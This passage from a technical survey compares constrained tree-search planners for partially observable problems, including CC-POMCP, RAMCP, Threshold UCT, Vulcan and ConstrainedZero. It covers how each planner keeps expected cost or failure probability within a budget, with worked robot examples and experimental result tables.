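The test used a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agent can listen before opening one. With a single λ, its value settled low, the agent opened a door immediately, and 59 of 100 runs ended over budget. With separate values of λ, the agent listened first, and the number of runs over budget fell to 27.

But both planners met the game's constraint, which was on expected cost. The budget was 0.9, and the average cost was 0.66 for the original planner, which uses one Lagrange multiplier, and 0.30 for the more careful planner, which uses many. The original planner did better on the stated objective because its average reward was higher, at −4.8 against −16.2. The general reason is that the best mixture of policies that are each optimal for some multiplier has at least as much expected reward as any other policy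 with the same expected cost. However, the mixture may combine a low-cost policy with one that is well over budget, in which case many individual runs exceed the budget even though the average doesn't. An operator who wants to avoid those runs needs a constraint on individual runs rather than on the average.

On a second task, in which an agent must find its position near a cliff, separate penalty weights looked better by either standard. The share of runs over budget fell from 10% to 2%, while the reward fell from 30.3 to 28.0, a small change given standard errors of more than 7. The extra weights need more data because each has to converge on its own.

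### Steering angles and other continuous choices

CC-POMCP needs a finite list of actions and observations. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) extends it to continuous ones by applying progressive widening to both. On the cliff task, with a budget of 0.1, all three of the paper's variants kept their average costs within the limit, but their average rewards ranged from −6.5 to 51.9.

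Their experiments also showed a bias in the cost estimates that affects any search of this type. UCT averages the costs of everything it tried below a node, including exploratory moves that the agent would never actually make. On the cliff task, the agent can step 1, 5 or 10 units towards a light that helps it find its position. After a step of 1 or 5, it can always continue safely, so both steps should have a true cost of zero. UCT's averages were 0.18 and 0.32, both over budget.

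To correct this, Jamgochian and colleagues pass up the tree the cost of the lowest-cost action at each node, instead of the cost of the action that the simulation took. The two estimates fell to 0.00, and the share of the search spent on the 5-unit step rose from 19% to 33%. This method introduces a different bias, because the agent will not always choose the lowest-cost action. At a node where the robot picks between its two roads, the minimum cost is zero, although the robot plans to take the short road half the time. With few samples, the minimum also favours actions whose sampled costs have been low by chance.

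Jamgochian and colleagues acknowledge that widening adds a further risk, since the search may never add the branch that contains the high cost. Researchers still use planners of this family as baselines. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) object that a single search has to serve two time scales. Short time steps let the robot react quickly but limit how far ahead the search can plan, while long ones allow good planning but make the robot react late. They move safety into a separate fast controller, and report fewer safety failures and more completed tasks than with constrained tree search.

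### RAMCP: search first, constrain afterwards

Chatterjee and colleagues' planner, RAMCP, does not use λ. The operator specifies a minimum total payoff and a limit φ on the probability of falling below it, and the planner maximises the average payoff subject to that limit. Later authors use RAMCP for a different problem.

RAMCP first runs an ordinary UCT search on reward alone. Whenever a simulation ends with a payoff above the minimum, the planner copies its whole path into a second tree, which it calls the explicit tree, and labels each branch with its exact probability from the model. Each node of this tree carries an upper bound U on the risk of failure. The bound is 0 at the end of a successful path and 1 wherever the planner has not yet found one. For an action it is

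$$U(s,a)=1-\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(1-U(s')\big)$$

and a node takes the lowest bound among its actions.

After the search, RAMCP solves a linear program over the explicit tree, whose variables are the probabilities that a policy passes along each branch. The program maximises expected payoff while keeping the total probability of the successful paths at or above 1 − φ. The agent then draws its action from the solution's distribution at the root. If the bound at the root is still above φ, no such solution exists, so the planner picks the action with the lowest bound and can report that it could not confirm the limit was met.

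Suppose that a crash would take the robot below the minimum payoff and that φ = 0.0005. One trip on the short road without a crash adds that outcome to the explicit tree with its exact probability of 0.999. No simulation has included a crash, so the crash keeps its bound of 1, and the bound for the short road is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001. One trip on the long road gives that road a bound of 0. After these two simulations, the program can mix the two roads equally. The planner must be able to read the probabilities from the model, which a black-box simulator would not allow. The exact calculations in the explicit tree also take time, and Chatterjee and colleagues name them as the main obstacle on larger problems.

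The search phase favors branches with high estimated rewards and does not account for the constraint, and the linear program can use only the branches that were visited. If the safe alternatives have low estimated rewards, the search samples them rarely, so the linear program relies on poor estimates of them.

### Threshold UCT: a curve at every node

Threshold UCT, by Kurečka and colleagues, stores the trade-off between cost and reward at each node instead of searching for a single weight λ on cost. The trade-off is a curve of the pairs of expected cost and expected reward that some policy can attain from that node. For the robot, the curve is a straight line from (0, 8) to (0.001, 10), so an expected cost of 0.0005 gives an expected reward of 9. The line's slope, 2 / 0.001 = 2,000, is the λ at which the two roads tie. When a curve has several straight segments, each has its own λ, so the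 planner does not have to guess in advance which λ its budget requires.

After each simulation, the planner recalculates the curves from the new leaf up to the root. Without discounting, and with 𝒞 for a curve, the two rules are

$$\mathcal{C}(s)=\mathrm{prune}\Big(\bigcup_a \mathcal{C}(s,a)\Big),\qquad \mathcal{C}(s,a)=\mathrm{prune}\Big(\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[(c,r)+\mathcal{C}(s')\big]\Big)$$

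At a decision node, the planner pools the points from all the actions' curves and prunes those that some mixture of the others can match or beat. At a chance node, it adds the immediate cost c and reward r to each outcome's curve. It then averages every combination of one point per curve, weighting each outcome by its estimated probability p̂.

Suppose the short road is closed on half of all days, and the robot learns whether it is open only at the turning. On open days the curve at the turning has corners (0, 8) and (0.001, 10). On closed days it is the single point (0, 8). The average of the two has corners (0, 8) and (0.0005, 9). With B = 0.0005, the robot can take the short road whenever it is open, without randomising, because the closures halve its expected cost. The planner therefore has to carry a budget of 0.001 into open days and 0 into closed days.

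To choose an action, the planner compares the corners with the budget. If all of them cost too much, it takes the action with the lowest cost. If all of them are affordable, it takes the one with the highest reward. Otherwise it takes the nearest corner on each side of the budget, with costs c_low and c_high, and plays the action behind the dearer one with probability

$$\frac{B-c_{\text{low}}}{c_{\text{high}}-c_{\text{low}}}$$

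For the robot this is 0.0005/0.001, or one half.

The planner applies the same rule inside the tree, so its simulations follow the mixtures that the agent would play. To encourage exploration, it shifts the points of a rarely tried action towards lower cost and higher reward, by an amount that shrinks as the action is tried more often. Each new leaf starts with the result of one default run and the point (0, 0), which represents the optimistic assumption that the agent can continue from there at no cost. Without that point, one unlucky default run could make a safe region seem to exceed the budget.

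### When no simulation has crashed

Now suppose that the robot has only a black-box simulator and runs 387 simulations. UCT, ignoring cost, sends 311 of them down the short road. Suppose also that none of those 311 crashes, which has a probability of 73%.

Until a simulation includes a crash, both roads have an average cost of zero in CC-POMCP. The short road is then worth 10 and the long road 8 whatever λ, the weight on cost, is, so the robot always takes the short road. After each of these simulations, the estimated cost at the root is 0.0005 below budget, so the planner lowers λ. If the first crash appears late in the search, λ is by then almost zero. With one crash in 311 trips, the estimated cost of the short road is 0.0032, and λ has to climb back to 622 before the search prefers the long road.

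Threshold UCT has no price to adjust, but its counts are the same. The short road's curve shrinks to the point (0, 10), which beats the long road's (0, 8), so the planner prunes the long road and takes the short one every time. RAMCP gives the same result if it is adapted to an expected-cost budget, as Kurečka and colleagues did for their comparison, and its probabilities are estimated by counting, because a crash that never occurred adds no cost to the linear program. The original RAMCP would do no better with counted probabilities, since 311 clean trips out of 311 leave no weight on the failure it allows for.

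With the true probabilities, Threshold UCT would also find the even mixture. The two algorithms still differ when the danger lies further down the tree. The original RAMCP treats an unexplored branch as certain failure, whereas Threshold UCT initially assumes that each new leaf has zero cost. RAMCP's assumption errs towards caution, while Threshold UCT makes its assumption to encourage exploration.

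The following table gives the probability with which the robot takes the short road.

| Planner and source of probabilities | No crash in 311 trips | One crash in 311 trips |
|---|---|---|
| CC-POMCP, black-box simulator | 100% | 16% if λ has settled, up to 100% if not |
| RAMCP for expected cost, counted | 100% | 16% |
| Threshold UCT, counted | 100% | 16% |
| Threshold UCT, true probabilities | 50% | 50% |
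| Original RAMCP, true probabilities | 50% | 50% |

Averaged over the possible crash counts in 311 simulated trips, a planner that treats its observed crash rate as the true one takes the short road 77% of the time. Its true expected cost is 0.00077, which is 54% over the budget, even though each decision was within the budget according to the planner's estimates. More simulations reduce the excess slowly. With 3,000 simulated trips on the short road per decision, it is still about 18%, because an underestimate of p adds more trips on the short road than an equally large overestimate removes. One remedy is to add cost information from outside the current search, as the planner C-MCTS does with a safety critic based on earlier searches.

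### How the three planners compare in practice

Kurečka and colleagues implemented all three planners in one program and compared them on three tasks. In Avoid, a robot collects gold on a grid and sometimes slips sideways. Stepping on a trap has a fixed probability of destroying the robot, which incurs a cost of 1. In SoftAvoid, stepping on a trap always adds a cost equal to that probability, and the run continues. In Manhattan, a vehicle in mid-town traffic accepts or declines maintenance jobs. A completed job earns a reward of 1, and a late one also incurs a cost of 0.1. The grids were either 6 × 6 or 25 × 25 squares. They varied the maps, budgets and other settings across about 4,000 configurations and ran each one 300 times.

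It defined success in two ways. A configuration is satisfied in the mean sense if the average cost of its 300 runs is at most B. It is satisfied in the weak sense if a statistical test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the true expected cost exceeds B + 0.05. The table gives the average number of simulations per decision and, in brackets, the share of configurations satisfied in the weak sense.

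| Task | Time limit per decision | Threshold UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small maps | 10 ms | 324 (86%) | 954 (64%) | 2,580 (75%) |
| SoftAvoid, small maps | 10 ms | 268 (100%) | 874 (97%) | 1,920 (87%) |
| Avoid, large maps | 50 ms | 1,017 (94%) | 2,634 (94%) | 1,378 (59%) |
| SoftAvoid, large maps | 50 ms | 1,041 (100%) | 2,587 (100%) | 1,458 (67%) |
| Manhattan | 500 ms | 387 (100%) | 349 (100%) | 427 (45%) |

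Updating whole curves is slow, and on the small maps Threshold UCT ran only a third as many simulations as CC-POMCP, but it still satisfied the constraint in more configurations. In Manhattan, the simulator took most of the time, so updating the curves barely reduced the number of simulations.

Threshold UCT kept its mean cost within budget on about 74% of the Manhattan configurations, and CC-POMCP did so on 94%. A planner that uses its budget exactly, as Threshold UCT tries to, will by chance slightly exceed it in about half of all sets of 300 runs. CC-POMCP's higher score doesn't make it the better planner, because it came from leaving most of the budget unused. CC-POMCP refused almost every job, and its payoff was up to ten times lower than Threshold UCT's. Kurečka and colleagues attribute this to the slow convergence of λ and to how CC-POMCP revises its budget between decisions.

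RAMCP had the opposite weakness. When it kept to the budget, it often earned as much reward as Threshold UCT, but in Manhattan it kept to the budget in only 25% of configurations in the mean sense and 45% in the weak sense. It did about as well as the others when the budget was zero and fell behind as the budget grew. Kurečka and colleagues attribute this to its search, which could tell whether an action had any cost but not how much. Lack of time was not the cause, since RAMCP often overran its time limit, taking about 25 ms on small maps where the limit was 10 ms. These results are weaker evidence about the original version of RAMCP, which used a different constraint and exact probabilities.

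The number of simulations mattered most on the large Avoid maps. Threshold UCT satisfied 49% of those configurations in the mean sense with 283 simulations per decision, 69% with 587 and 76% with 1,017. CC-POMCP, which was cautious from the start, rose only from 73% with 584 simulations to 77% with 2,634. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that Threshold UCT comes arbitrarily close to the budget with enough simulations, but their theorem does not give the number needed.

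The weak sense allows an excess that would be enormous in some applications. In Avoid with a budget of zero, a planner could destroy the robot in a few runs out of every hundred and still pass. The traps also struck fairly often, with probabilities between 0.02 and 0.5, so 149 visits are enough for a 95% chance of seeing even the least likely one strike. The robot's crash is twenty times less likely than that trap striking.

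## How should the remaining budget be updated after each decision?

After each real move, CC-POMCP, RAMCP and Threshold UCT must set how much of the budget the next search may use. With a bad update rule, the whole episode can violate the constraint even though every search satisfies it.

Take an agent that may accept an even gamble as often as it likes. A win earns a reward of 1, while a loss costs 1 and ends the episode. The budget is B = 0.5. The first search finds that gambling once and then stopping has an expected cost of 0.5, so the agent gambles. If it wins, it has incurred no cost, and leaving the budget at 0.5 seems natural. The next search then finds the same plan and the agent gambles again. Two gambles have an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and k gambles have an expected cost of

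$$1-2^{-k}$$

which is 0.97 for five gambles and approaches 1. Yet no search ever approved a plan that cost more than 0.5.

After a win, the remaining budget should be 0 and the agent should stop. The original 0.5 was the average of a cost of 1 after a loss and 0 after a win, so the chance of losing had already used up the whole budget, even though the agent won.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) describes the update as "spending" part of the constraint on the way to a state. It works through an example from Haviv (1996) in which a process may be in bad states at most 12.5% of the time on average. The process has an even chance of entering a region where it will be in bad states 20% of the time, whatever the agent does. If it avoids that region, the agent can choose an option with 10% bad time or one with a lower reward and less bad time.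 At that point the 10% option looks acceptable because it is below the limit. But the avoided region still contributes half of 20%, or 10 percentage points, to the average. That leaves 2.5 points, which, divided by the one-half chance of avoiding the region, allow only 5% bad time.

### Two conditions for a sound update

Kurečka and colleagues set out two conditions that an update should meet. Let c be the immediate cost, B′(s′) the budget carried into the next state s′, and C_min(s′) the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from s′ according to the tree's estimates. Without discounting, the conditions are

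$$\mathbb{E}\big[c+B'(s')\big]\le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad B'(s')\ge C_{\min}(s')$$

Under the accounting condition, on the left, the expected cost incurred plus the expected remaining budget must not exceed the old budget. Under the attainability condition, on the right, the agent must be able to keep to the new budget, but this applies only if the old budget was attainable.

If the estimates are right, the two conditions together are enough to keep the expected cost within B. This follows by induction backwards from the end of the episode. After the last step, no further cost is incurred, which gives the base case. For an earlier step, suppose the agent can keep its expected cost within B′(s′) from every next state s′. Then its expected cost from the present state is at most the average of c + B′(s′), which is at most B by the accounting condition.

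The gamble shows why a planner needs both conditions. Suppose the planner subtracts the cost that occurred, leaving a budget of 0.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss. The average of c + B′ is still 0.5, so the accounting condition holds. But the agent can't meet a budget of −0.5, because later costs can't be negative. If the planner replaces the negative budget with zero, the average rises to 0.75 and the accounting condition fails.

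The same pair of conditions appears in exact dynamic programming. In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Chow and Pavone (2015) have the planner choose each action together with a budget for every possible outcome. They include the remaining budget in the state, so the best action doesn't depend on the rest of the history. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies this idea to agents that learn from recorded data. Its method subtracts costs as they occur, calculates beforehand whether the remaining budget is enough to finish safely, and blocks actions for which it isn't.

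### How Threshold UCT divides a budget

Threshold UCT takes the new budget from the cost-reward curves in its tree, instead of solving the problem for every possible budget as exact dynamic programming must.

The planner first adjusts the budget for the action it drew at random. If the robot chooses between its two roads with equal probability under B = 0.0005 and draws the short one, the budget becomes 0.001, that road's expected cost. If it draws the long road, the budget becomes 0, so the average is still 0.0005. The planner must then divide the adjusted budget, B_a, among the action's possible outcomes, and there are three cases.

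In the mixing case, B_a lies within the range of costs on the action's curve. The planner finds the point on this curve with cost B_a. That point is an average of points, one from each outcome's curve, and the cost of each point becomes that outcome's budget. For the gamble, the point with cost 0.5 combines a loss with stopping after a win, so the budget after a win is 0.

The surplus case arises when B_a is larger than the cost of the most expensive point on the curve. Consider an action with no immediate cost that leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. At the most expensive point, the agent spends 0.2 from the good state and 0.6 from the bad one, an average of 0.4, but B_a is 0.5. According to the estimates, the extra 0.1 can't buy any more reward. The estimated costs may be too low, however, and discarding the surplus could make later searches needlessly strict. The planner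 therefore shares it out:

$$B'(s')=c_{s'}+(B_a-c_{\max})\,\frac{M-c_{s'}}{\bar c+M-c_{\max}}$$

Here c_{s′} is the outcome's cost at the highest-cost point, c_max the cost of that point, c̄ the mean immediate cost, and M the largest total cost a run could incur. With M = 1, the good state gets a budget of 0.33 and the bad state 0.67, which average 0.5.

In the unfeasible case, even the lowest-cost plan exceeds B_a. Suppose the good and bad states are equally likely and have lowest attainable costs of 0.4 and 0.8, an average of 0.6, while B_a is again 0.5. The planner assigns the whole shortfall of 0.1 to whichever outcome occurs, dividing it by that outcome's probability and subtracting the result, 0.2, from the outcome's lowest attainable cost. The remaining budget is then 0.2 in the good state or 0.6 in the bad one. Neither is attainable, so the planner keeps choosing the lowest-cost action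 until further simulations lower its cost estimates.

These formulas need a curve for the outcome that occurred. If no simulation reached that outcome, Threshold UCT can only subtract the immediate cost, as in the simple rule that failed on the gamble.

### Where RAMCP and CC-POMCP go wrong

Kurečka and colleagues found that RAMCP sometimes violates the accounting condition. Its remaining budget then grows so large that the constraint in effect no longer limits the planner. They saw this often in Manhattan, where costs are easy to underestimate.

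RAMCP's usual update is reasonable. The solution of its linear program includes the plan's risk of failure after each possible outcome, and the planner uses that risk as its new limit. For the gamble, the new limit after a win is 0. However, the original pseudocode by Chatterjee and colleagues can also raise the limit abruptly to 1. If no simulation has reached the minimum payoff, the upper bound on the risk at the root is 1. The planner then takes the action with the highest average payoff and sets the limit to 1 for every outcome, so even a limit of 0.05 no longer applies for the rest of the episode.

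This is consistent with the guarantee that Chatterjee and colleagues prove for RAMCP with exact probabilities. The probability of ending below the minimum payoff is at most the larger of φ and the root's risk bound after the first search. This holds however short the search was, but it doesn't limit the probability when the risk bound is 1.

CC-POMCP's update rule violates the attainability condition. After each move, it subtracts the mean immediate cost of the chosen action from the budget and adjusts for the actions it might have drawn instead. This handles the gamble correctly, since 0.5 − 0.5 leaves a budget of zero after a win. It fails when a chance outcome at one step determines a cost that comes later.

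The supplement to the Threshold UCT paper gives an example in which CC-POMCP exceeds a budget of 0.5 in expectation. An action with no immediate cost leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. The bad state always leads to a cost of 1, while in the good state the agent can accept cost in return for reward. CC-POMCP keeps the budget at 0.5 in both states. The agent can't stay within that budget in the bad state, and it uses the full 0.5 in the good state, so the expected cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A sound rule would set the budget to 1 in the bad state and 0 in the good state.

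In their text, Lee and colleagues describe a different update from the one in their pseudocode. They set the new budget to the tree's estimate of the expected cost from the node the agent has reached. If that estimate were exact, the update would give the right budgets here.

### When a sound rule permits a bad decision

A sound update can allow the agent to incur the highest expected cost in the situations that look worst. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that must choose between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A has a higher reward but a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks has a cost of 10. The budget is an expected cost of 5. Before choosing, the rover gets a reading from a rock sensor that is right 80% of the time. Tunnel A has an expected cost of 8 after a report of rocks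 and 2 after a clear report. The average is 5, which is within the budget, so under the best plan the rover enters tunnel A even after a report of rocks, although tunnel B is free of rocks. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

The effect can be extreme after unlikely events. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal policy is to squander the winnings, because an event this rare barely affects the average.

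Ho and colleagues therefore require the agent to stay within budget after every possible history. Their update subtracts only the mean immediate cost, much as CC-POMCP's does, but their planner forbids any action that could lead to a state where the new budget is unattainable. The planner would reject the action in the supplement's counterexample, because the bad state costs 1 and the budget there would be 0.5. This restriction loses the agent some average reward. Under B = 0.0005, the delivery robot would have to stay on the long road and earn 8 instead of 9, since actually taking the short road uses up 0.001.

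In their experiments, replanning alone did not solve the problem. The table below compares a planner that fixes its whole policy at the start, the same planner with replanning at every step, and the stricter method. Tunnels is a larger version of the cave task.

| Task | Measure | Planned once | Replanned at each step | Budget kept after every history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnels | Runs over budget | 50% | 31% | 0% |
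| Tunnels | Average reward | 1.61 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| Small Rocksample | Runs over budget | 51% | 78% | 0% |
| Small Rocksample | Average reward | 10.43 | 1.68 | 6.52 |

A run counts as over budget if the remaining budget becomes negative under Ho and colleagues' update. This standard favours their method, since the other two aim only to satisfy the constraint on average, as measured from the start. The loss of reward from replanning is harder to dismiss. If the planner chooses an action because it expects to take a risk later, and then rejects that risk after replanning, the result may be worse than if it had planned cautiously from the beginning.

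### A separate price for each node

CC-POMCP uses a single weight on cost, λ, which causes a related problem inside the search. For example, three plans might have costs of 0, 1 and 3 and rewards of 0, 4 and 15, under a budget of 1. The middle plan beats the zero-cost plan only if λ is below 4, and it beats the cost-3 plan only if λ is above 5.5. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the search tends to neglect the middle plan. Choosing the cost-3 plan a third of the time and the zero-cost plan otherwise would earn 5 on average, more than the middle plan's 4, and would meet the budget on average, but a third of the runs would exceed it with a cost of 3.

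To set a separate price at each node s, the method of Stocco and colleagues also tracks a remaining budget B(s) there. Without discounting, the updates are

$$\lambda(s)\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda(s)+\alpha\,(\hat Q_C(s,a)-B(s))\big\},\qquad B(s')=B(s)-\bar c(s,a)$$

where α is the step size, Q̂_C(s,a) the estimated total cost after taking action a, and c̄(s,a) its mean immediate cost.

The change reduced the share of runs over budget on the tiger and cliff tasks, and it also shifted the search towards better actions. On the cliff task, where the largest safe step is 5 units, the share of simulations that began with that step rose from 49% to 63%. The agent chose it 82% of the time, up from 65%, and stopped taking the 10-unit step, which it had chosen 9% of the time.

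Separate Lagrange multipliers showed no benefit in a third task, storing carbon dioxide underground with a leakage budget of zero. Nine of ten runs went over budget with separate multipliers and eight of ten with a single one, and average rewards were almost equal. Stocco and colleagues explain that one high multiplier is suitable everywhere when the budget is zero.

Giving each state its own Lagrange multiplier doesn't fix how the budget is divided. The formula for B(s′) gives every outcome of an action the same amount, so in the supplement's counterexample it again carries 0.5 into both states. The multiplier in the bad state would keep rising without any effect, because the agent has no option there that uses less of the budget. The multiplier in the good state would settle at a level that lets the agent use 0.5.

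### How errors add up over an episode

Even a sound update relies on estimates, which can be wrong each time the planner replans. The runs in Manhattan lasted 200 steps. If each of 200 decisions had an independent 5% chance of a wrong safety judgement, an episode would contain ten wrong judgements on average, and the chance of having none would be 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500.

To keep the chance of any wrong judgement in the episode to at most 5%, the planner can divide that 5% equally among the 200 decisions, so that each gets δ = 0.05/200 = 0.00025. This works even if the errors are not independent, because the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual error probabilities. Kurečka and colleagues use the same division in their convergence proof, but they start from a much smaller total because one bad run could incur the maximum cost at every step.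 With 200 steps, costs of up to 1 per step and a permitted excess of 0.05, their formula limits each search's error probability to 1 in 1.6 million.

Dividing the error probability δ equally among 200 decisions requires fairly few extra simulations. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.001 for one action takes 8,290 simulations without a failure at δ = 0.00025, compared with 2,995 at δ = 0.05. Dividing the safety limit as well requires far more. If 0.001 is the limit for the whole episode and each decision gets an equal share, the planner needs about 1.66 million failure-free simulations per decision.

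The calculation with independent errors is too pessimistic when decisions share data. Threshold UCT keeps its counts of state transitions and adds to them in every search, so repeated decisions about the same hazard depend largely on the same evidence. In the extreme case, all 200 decisions rely on a single estimate with a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance of any wrong judgement is 5% instead of nearly 100%. But if that estimate is wrong, all 200 judgements are wrong, so the average number of wrong judgements is still ten.

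A wrong judgement also does not always lead to an accident. If the planner wrongly accepts a crash probability of 0.001 ten times, the chance of a real crash is only about 1%. Many decisions may have no serious hazard within reach, and a later search can correct an earlier mistake while a safe route is still open. Dividing the allowance equally ignores these differences. A planner that can identify the dangerous decisions can reserve most of its allowance and simulations for them.

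For expected cost, the kind of error matters more than the number of decisions. A planner that underestimates every crash probability by 20% exceeds its budget by a quarter, whether the episode has 2 steps or 200. If it misses hazards entirely, however, the excess grows with the number of decisions. Suppose the delivery robot has a total budget of 0.01 for 200 trips, is repaired after each crash, and discards its counts after every trip. If each search simulates the short road 311 times, 73% of the searches contain no crash, and the planner then takes that road without deducting anything from the budget. This happens on about 146 trips, which have a total true expected cost of 0.15, roughly fifteen times the budget.

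## How does tree search limit the probability of failure?

If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost equals the probability of a crash over any number of steps, as it does on the robot's single trip:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_t\Big]=\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{failure at any step up to }H)$$

A chance constraint with limit φ is therefore an expected-cost constraint with B = φ, as Ayton and Williams note in *Vulcan* (2018). Planners such as Threshold UCT can handle it unchanged.

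The two constraints are no longer equivalent if the episode continues after a crash. Over a thousand trips with repairs, a robot that always takes the short road has a 63% chance of at least one crash but an expected cost of 1. A limit of φ = 0.64 therefore permits the short road on every trip, while a budget of B = 0.64 permits it on only 640. The planner can make the expected cost equal the probability of a crash again by assigning a cost only to the first crash and recording in the state whether it has happened. But later crashes then add no cost, so the constraint does not limit them.

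Ayton and Williams end the episode at a failure because they have disasters in mind, such as the loss of a vehicle. Ending it there means they don't need to decide how an agent should act afterwards, but it also changes the objective, since a crash now loses the reward from all later trips. Even with no safety limit, the robot would take the long road until about 220 trips remained. Before then, the 0.001 chance of a crash would reduce expected future reward by more than the 2 units gained by taking the other road.

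### Vulcan: a risk test for each history

A chance constraint links branches of the tree that otherwise have nothing to do with each other, because risk taken on one branch leaves less for the rest. Ayton and Williams' planner, Vulcan, replaces the constraint with a test that each history (a complete sequence of states and actions) must pass on its own. Let p_t be the probability that the action at step t causes an immediate failure. A history without failures has the sequence risk

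$$\rho(h)=\frac{1}{\prod_t(1-p_t)}-1$$

and a history that ends in failure has a sequence risk of zero. With a single step, the safe history occurs with probability 1 − p and has a risk of p/(1 − p), so the average is p. Ayton and Williams prove that the same holds for any number of steps and branches: the average of ρ over a policy's histories is the policy's probability of failure. If every history passes the test ρ(h) ≤ φ, the policy as a whole must satisfy the chance constraint.

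The test also rejects some policies that satisfy the constraint. Ten trips on the short road have a 0.9955% chance of a crash, just within a limit of 1%, but their sequence risk is 1.0055%, so Vulcan would allow only nine. Vulcan also can't offset a risky history with a safe one, and it never randomises its policies. Ayton and Williams prefer fixed policies because people can interpret and repeat them more easily.

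Vulcan lets φ depend on reward. In Ayton and Williams' example, the operators of a vehicle exploring the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa would accept more danger near an obstacle if the samples there were valuable enough. They supply a function φ(R), the highest acceptable probability of failure for a policy with expected reward R. The function must never fall as R rises, and it must be concave, so that each extra unit of reward raises the acceptable risk by no more than the one before. The proof relies on concavity to get from a test on each history to a statement about the average. When testing a history, Vulcan uses the mean reward of each action taken, because otherwise one unlikely outcome with a low reward could rule out a good action.

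The search follows UCT but keeps every state down to the horizon. When a complete history fails the test, Vulcan deletes the history's last action, corrects the counts and continues from the node above. If a node has no actions left, Vulcan also deletes the action that led to it. After the search, a "cleanup" step checks the immediate outcomes of the chosen policy that no simulation has reached. The method requires a model that supplies p_t and lists the possible outcomes of each action. With such a model, one visit to the short road is enough to record its risk of 0.001.

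Ayton and Williams tested Vulcan on a game with three slot machines, each with a known probability, between 0.0005 and 0.0015, of breaking and ending the game. For games of two to eight plays, the best policy that passes the test earned at most 3.3% less than the best deterministic policy. With ten plays and φ = 0.0125, Vulcan needed 310 seconds to return a complete policy in every run, with an average loss of 1.2%. RAO*, an exact search guided by estimates of reward and risk, took 3,516 seconds. A larger task, moving a vehicle among obstacles, had about 3.5 × 10^13 possible histories. After three minutes of planning, Vulcan's policy took the vehicle through a narrow gap only when the samples indicated enough reward.

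If the search stops early, the guarantee covers only the explored part of the tree, as if the run ended at its leaves. In the slot machine game, for example, the estimated reward of Vulcan's policies could fall as Vulcan got more time. The early policies looked better partly because the search had not yet found the histories that broke the limit.

### Counting failures along a path

A planner that has no formula for the risk must estimate it by counting failures in simulations. Carpin (2024), in *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, considers a robot that collects rewards at different places, such as soil samples in a vineyard, and must reach its destination before its time or energy runs out. Travel times are random, and the probability of running out must be at most φ. The planner is given the distribution of each travel time,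 but it estimates the total for a path by sampling.

For each new leaf, the planner simulates S continuations and records their average reward and the share F that run out. The search selects nodes by Q̂(1 − F) plus the usual exploration bonus. When it passes results back up the tree, each node takes the reward and F of the highest-reward path whose F is at most φ, rather than an average over paths. If no path qualifies at the root, the robot heads straight for its destination.

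Picking the best of many noisy estimates favours paths that look good by chance. Suppose the failure limit φ is 0.05 and a path really fails 10% of the time. A check of 100 continuations will still pass it in 6% of cases. If the search compares ten such paths, there is a 45% chance that at least one passes, and if that path has a high reward, the search will pass its value up to the root. This problem disappears as S grows without limit, which is the case Carpin's theorem covers. Lateness builds up from ordinary delays, so simulations provide evidence about it much sooner than about a rare crash.

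To save time, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2024), in *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using a GNN*, replaced the simulated continuations with a neural network that predicts both the reward and the failure probability. They report that the network also works on kinds of problem it was not trained on. However, *N(CO)$^2$* (2026), which applies neural combinatorial optimisation to the same task, reports that failure estimates from this kind of network generalise poorly.

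### When the agent cannot see the state

Most planners with chance constraints assume that the agent sees only part of its situation. It then holds a belief b, a probability distribution over the possible states. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;p(o\mid a,s')\sum_s p(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

Suppose the short road crosses a bridge that is damaged with probability 0.1. A damaged bridge causes a crash 1% of the time and a sound one never does, so the overall probability of a crash is still 0.001. Before choosing a road, the robot gets a reading from a sensor that is right 80% of the time. The sensor reports damage on 26% of trips, and such a report raises the probability of damage to 31% and the crash risk to 0.0031. A report of no damage lowers the crash risk to 0.00027.

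A planner can treat the belief as the state and search as before. In large problems it stores the belief as a set of particles, each one a possible state. As *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) describes, the widely used planner POMCP builds these sets from the simulated runs that pass through each node, so a node with ten visits has at most ten particles. Other planners carry a full set, often of 500 particles, from node to node. Each visit to a node then tests every particle in the set, which makes hazards easier to find but takes far more computation.

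### ConstrainedZero: a learned risk and a moving limit

Simulating continuations for whole sets of particles takes a lot of computation. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a neural network on complete episodes. Given a summary of the belief, the network returns an estimated value, a set of promising actions and a probability of failure. To train the failure estimate, the method labels each step of an episode 1 if a failure occurs at that step or later, and 0 otherwise. The failure estimate therefore draws on many episodes, much as safety critics do for expected cost.

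The search, called Δ-MCTS, combines the immediate failure probability p of an action with the probability p′ of a later failure:

$$p+\kappa\,(1-p)\,p'$$

The factor 1 − p appears because a later failure adds to the risk only if the agent survives the current step. The discount κ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 understates the risk of later failures. F(b,a) is the average of these risk estimates over all visits to action a at belief b.

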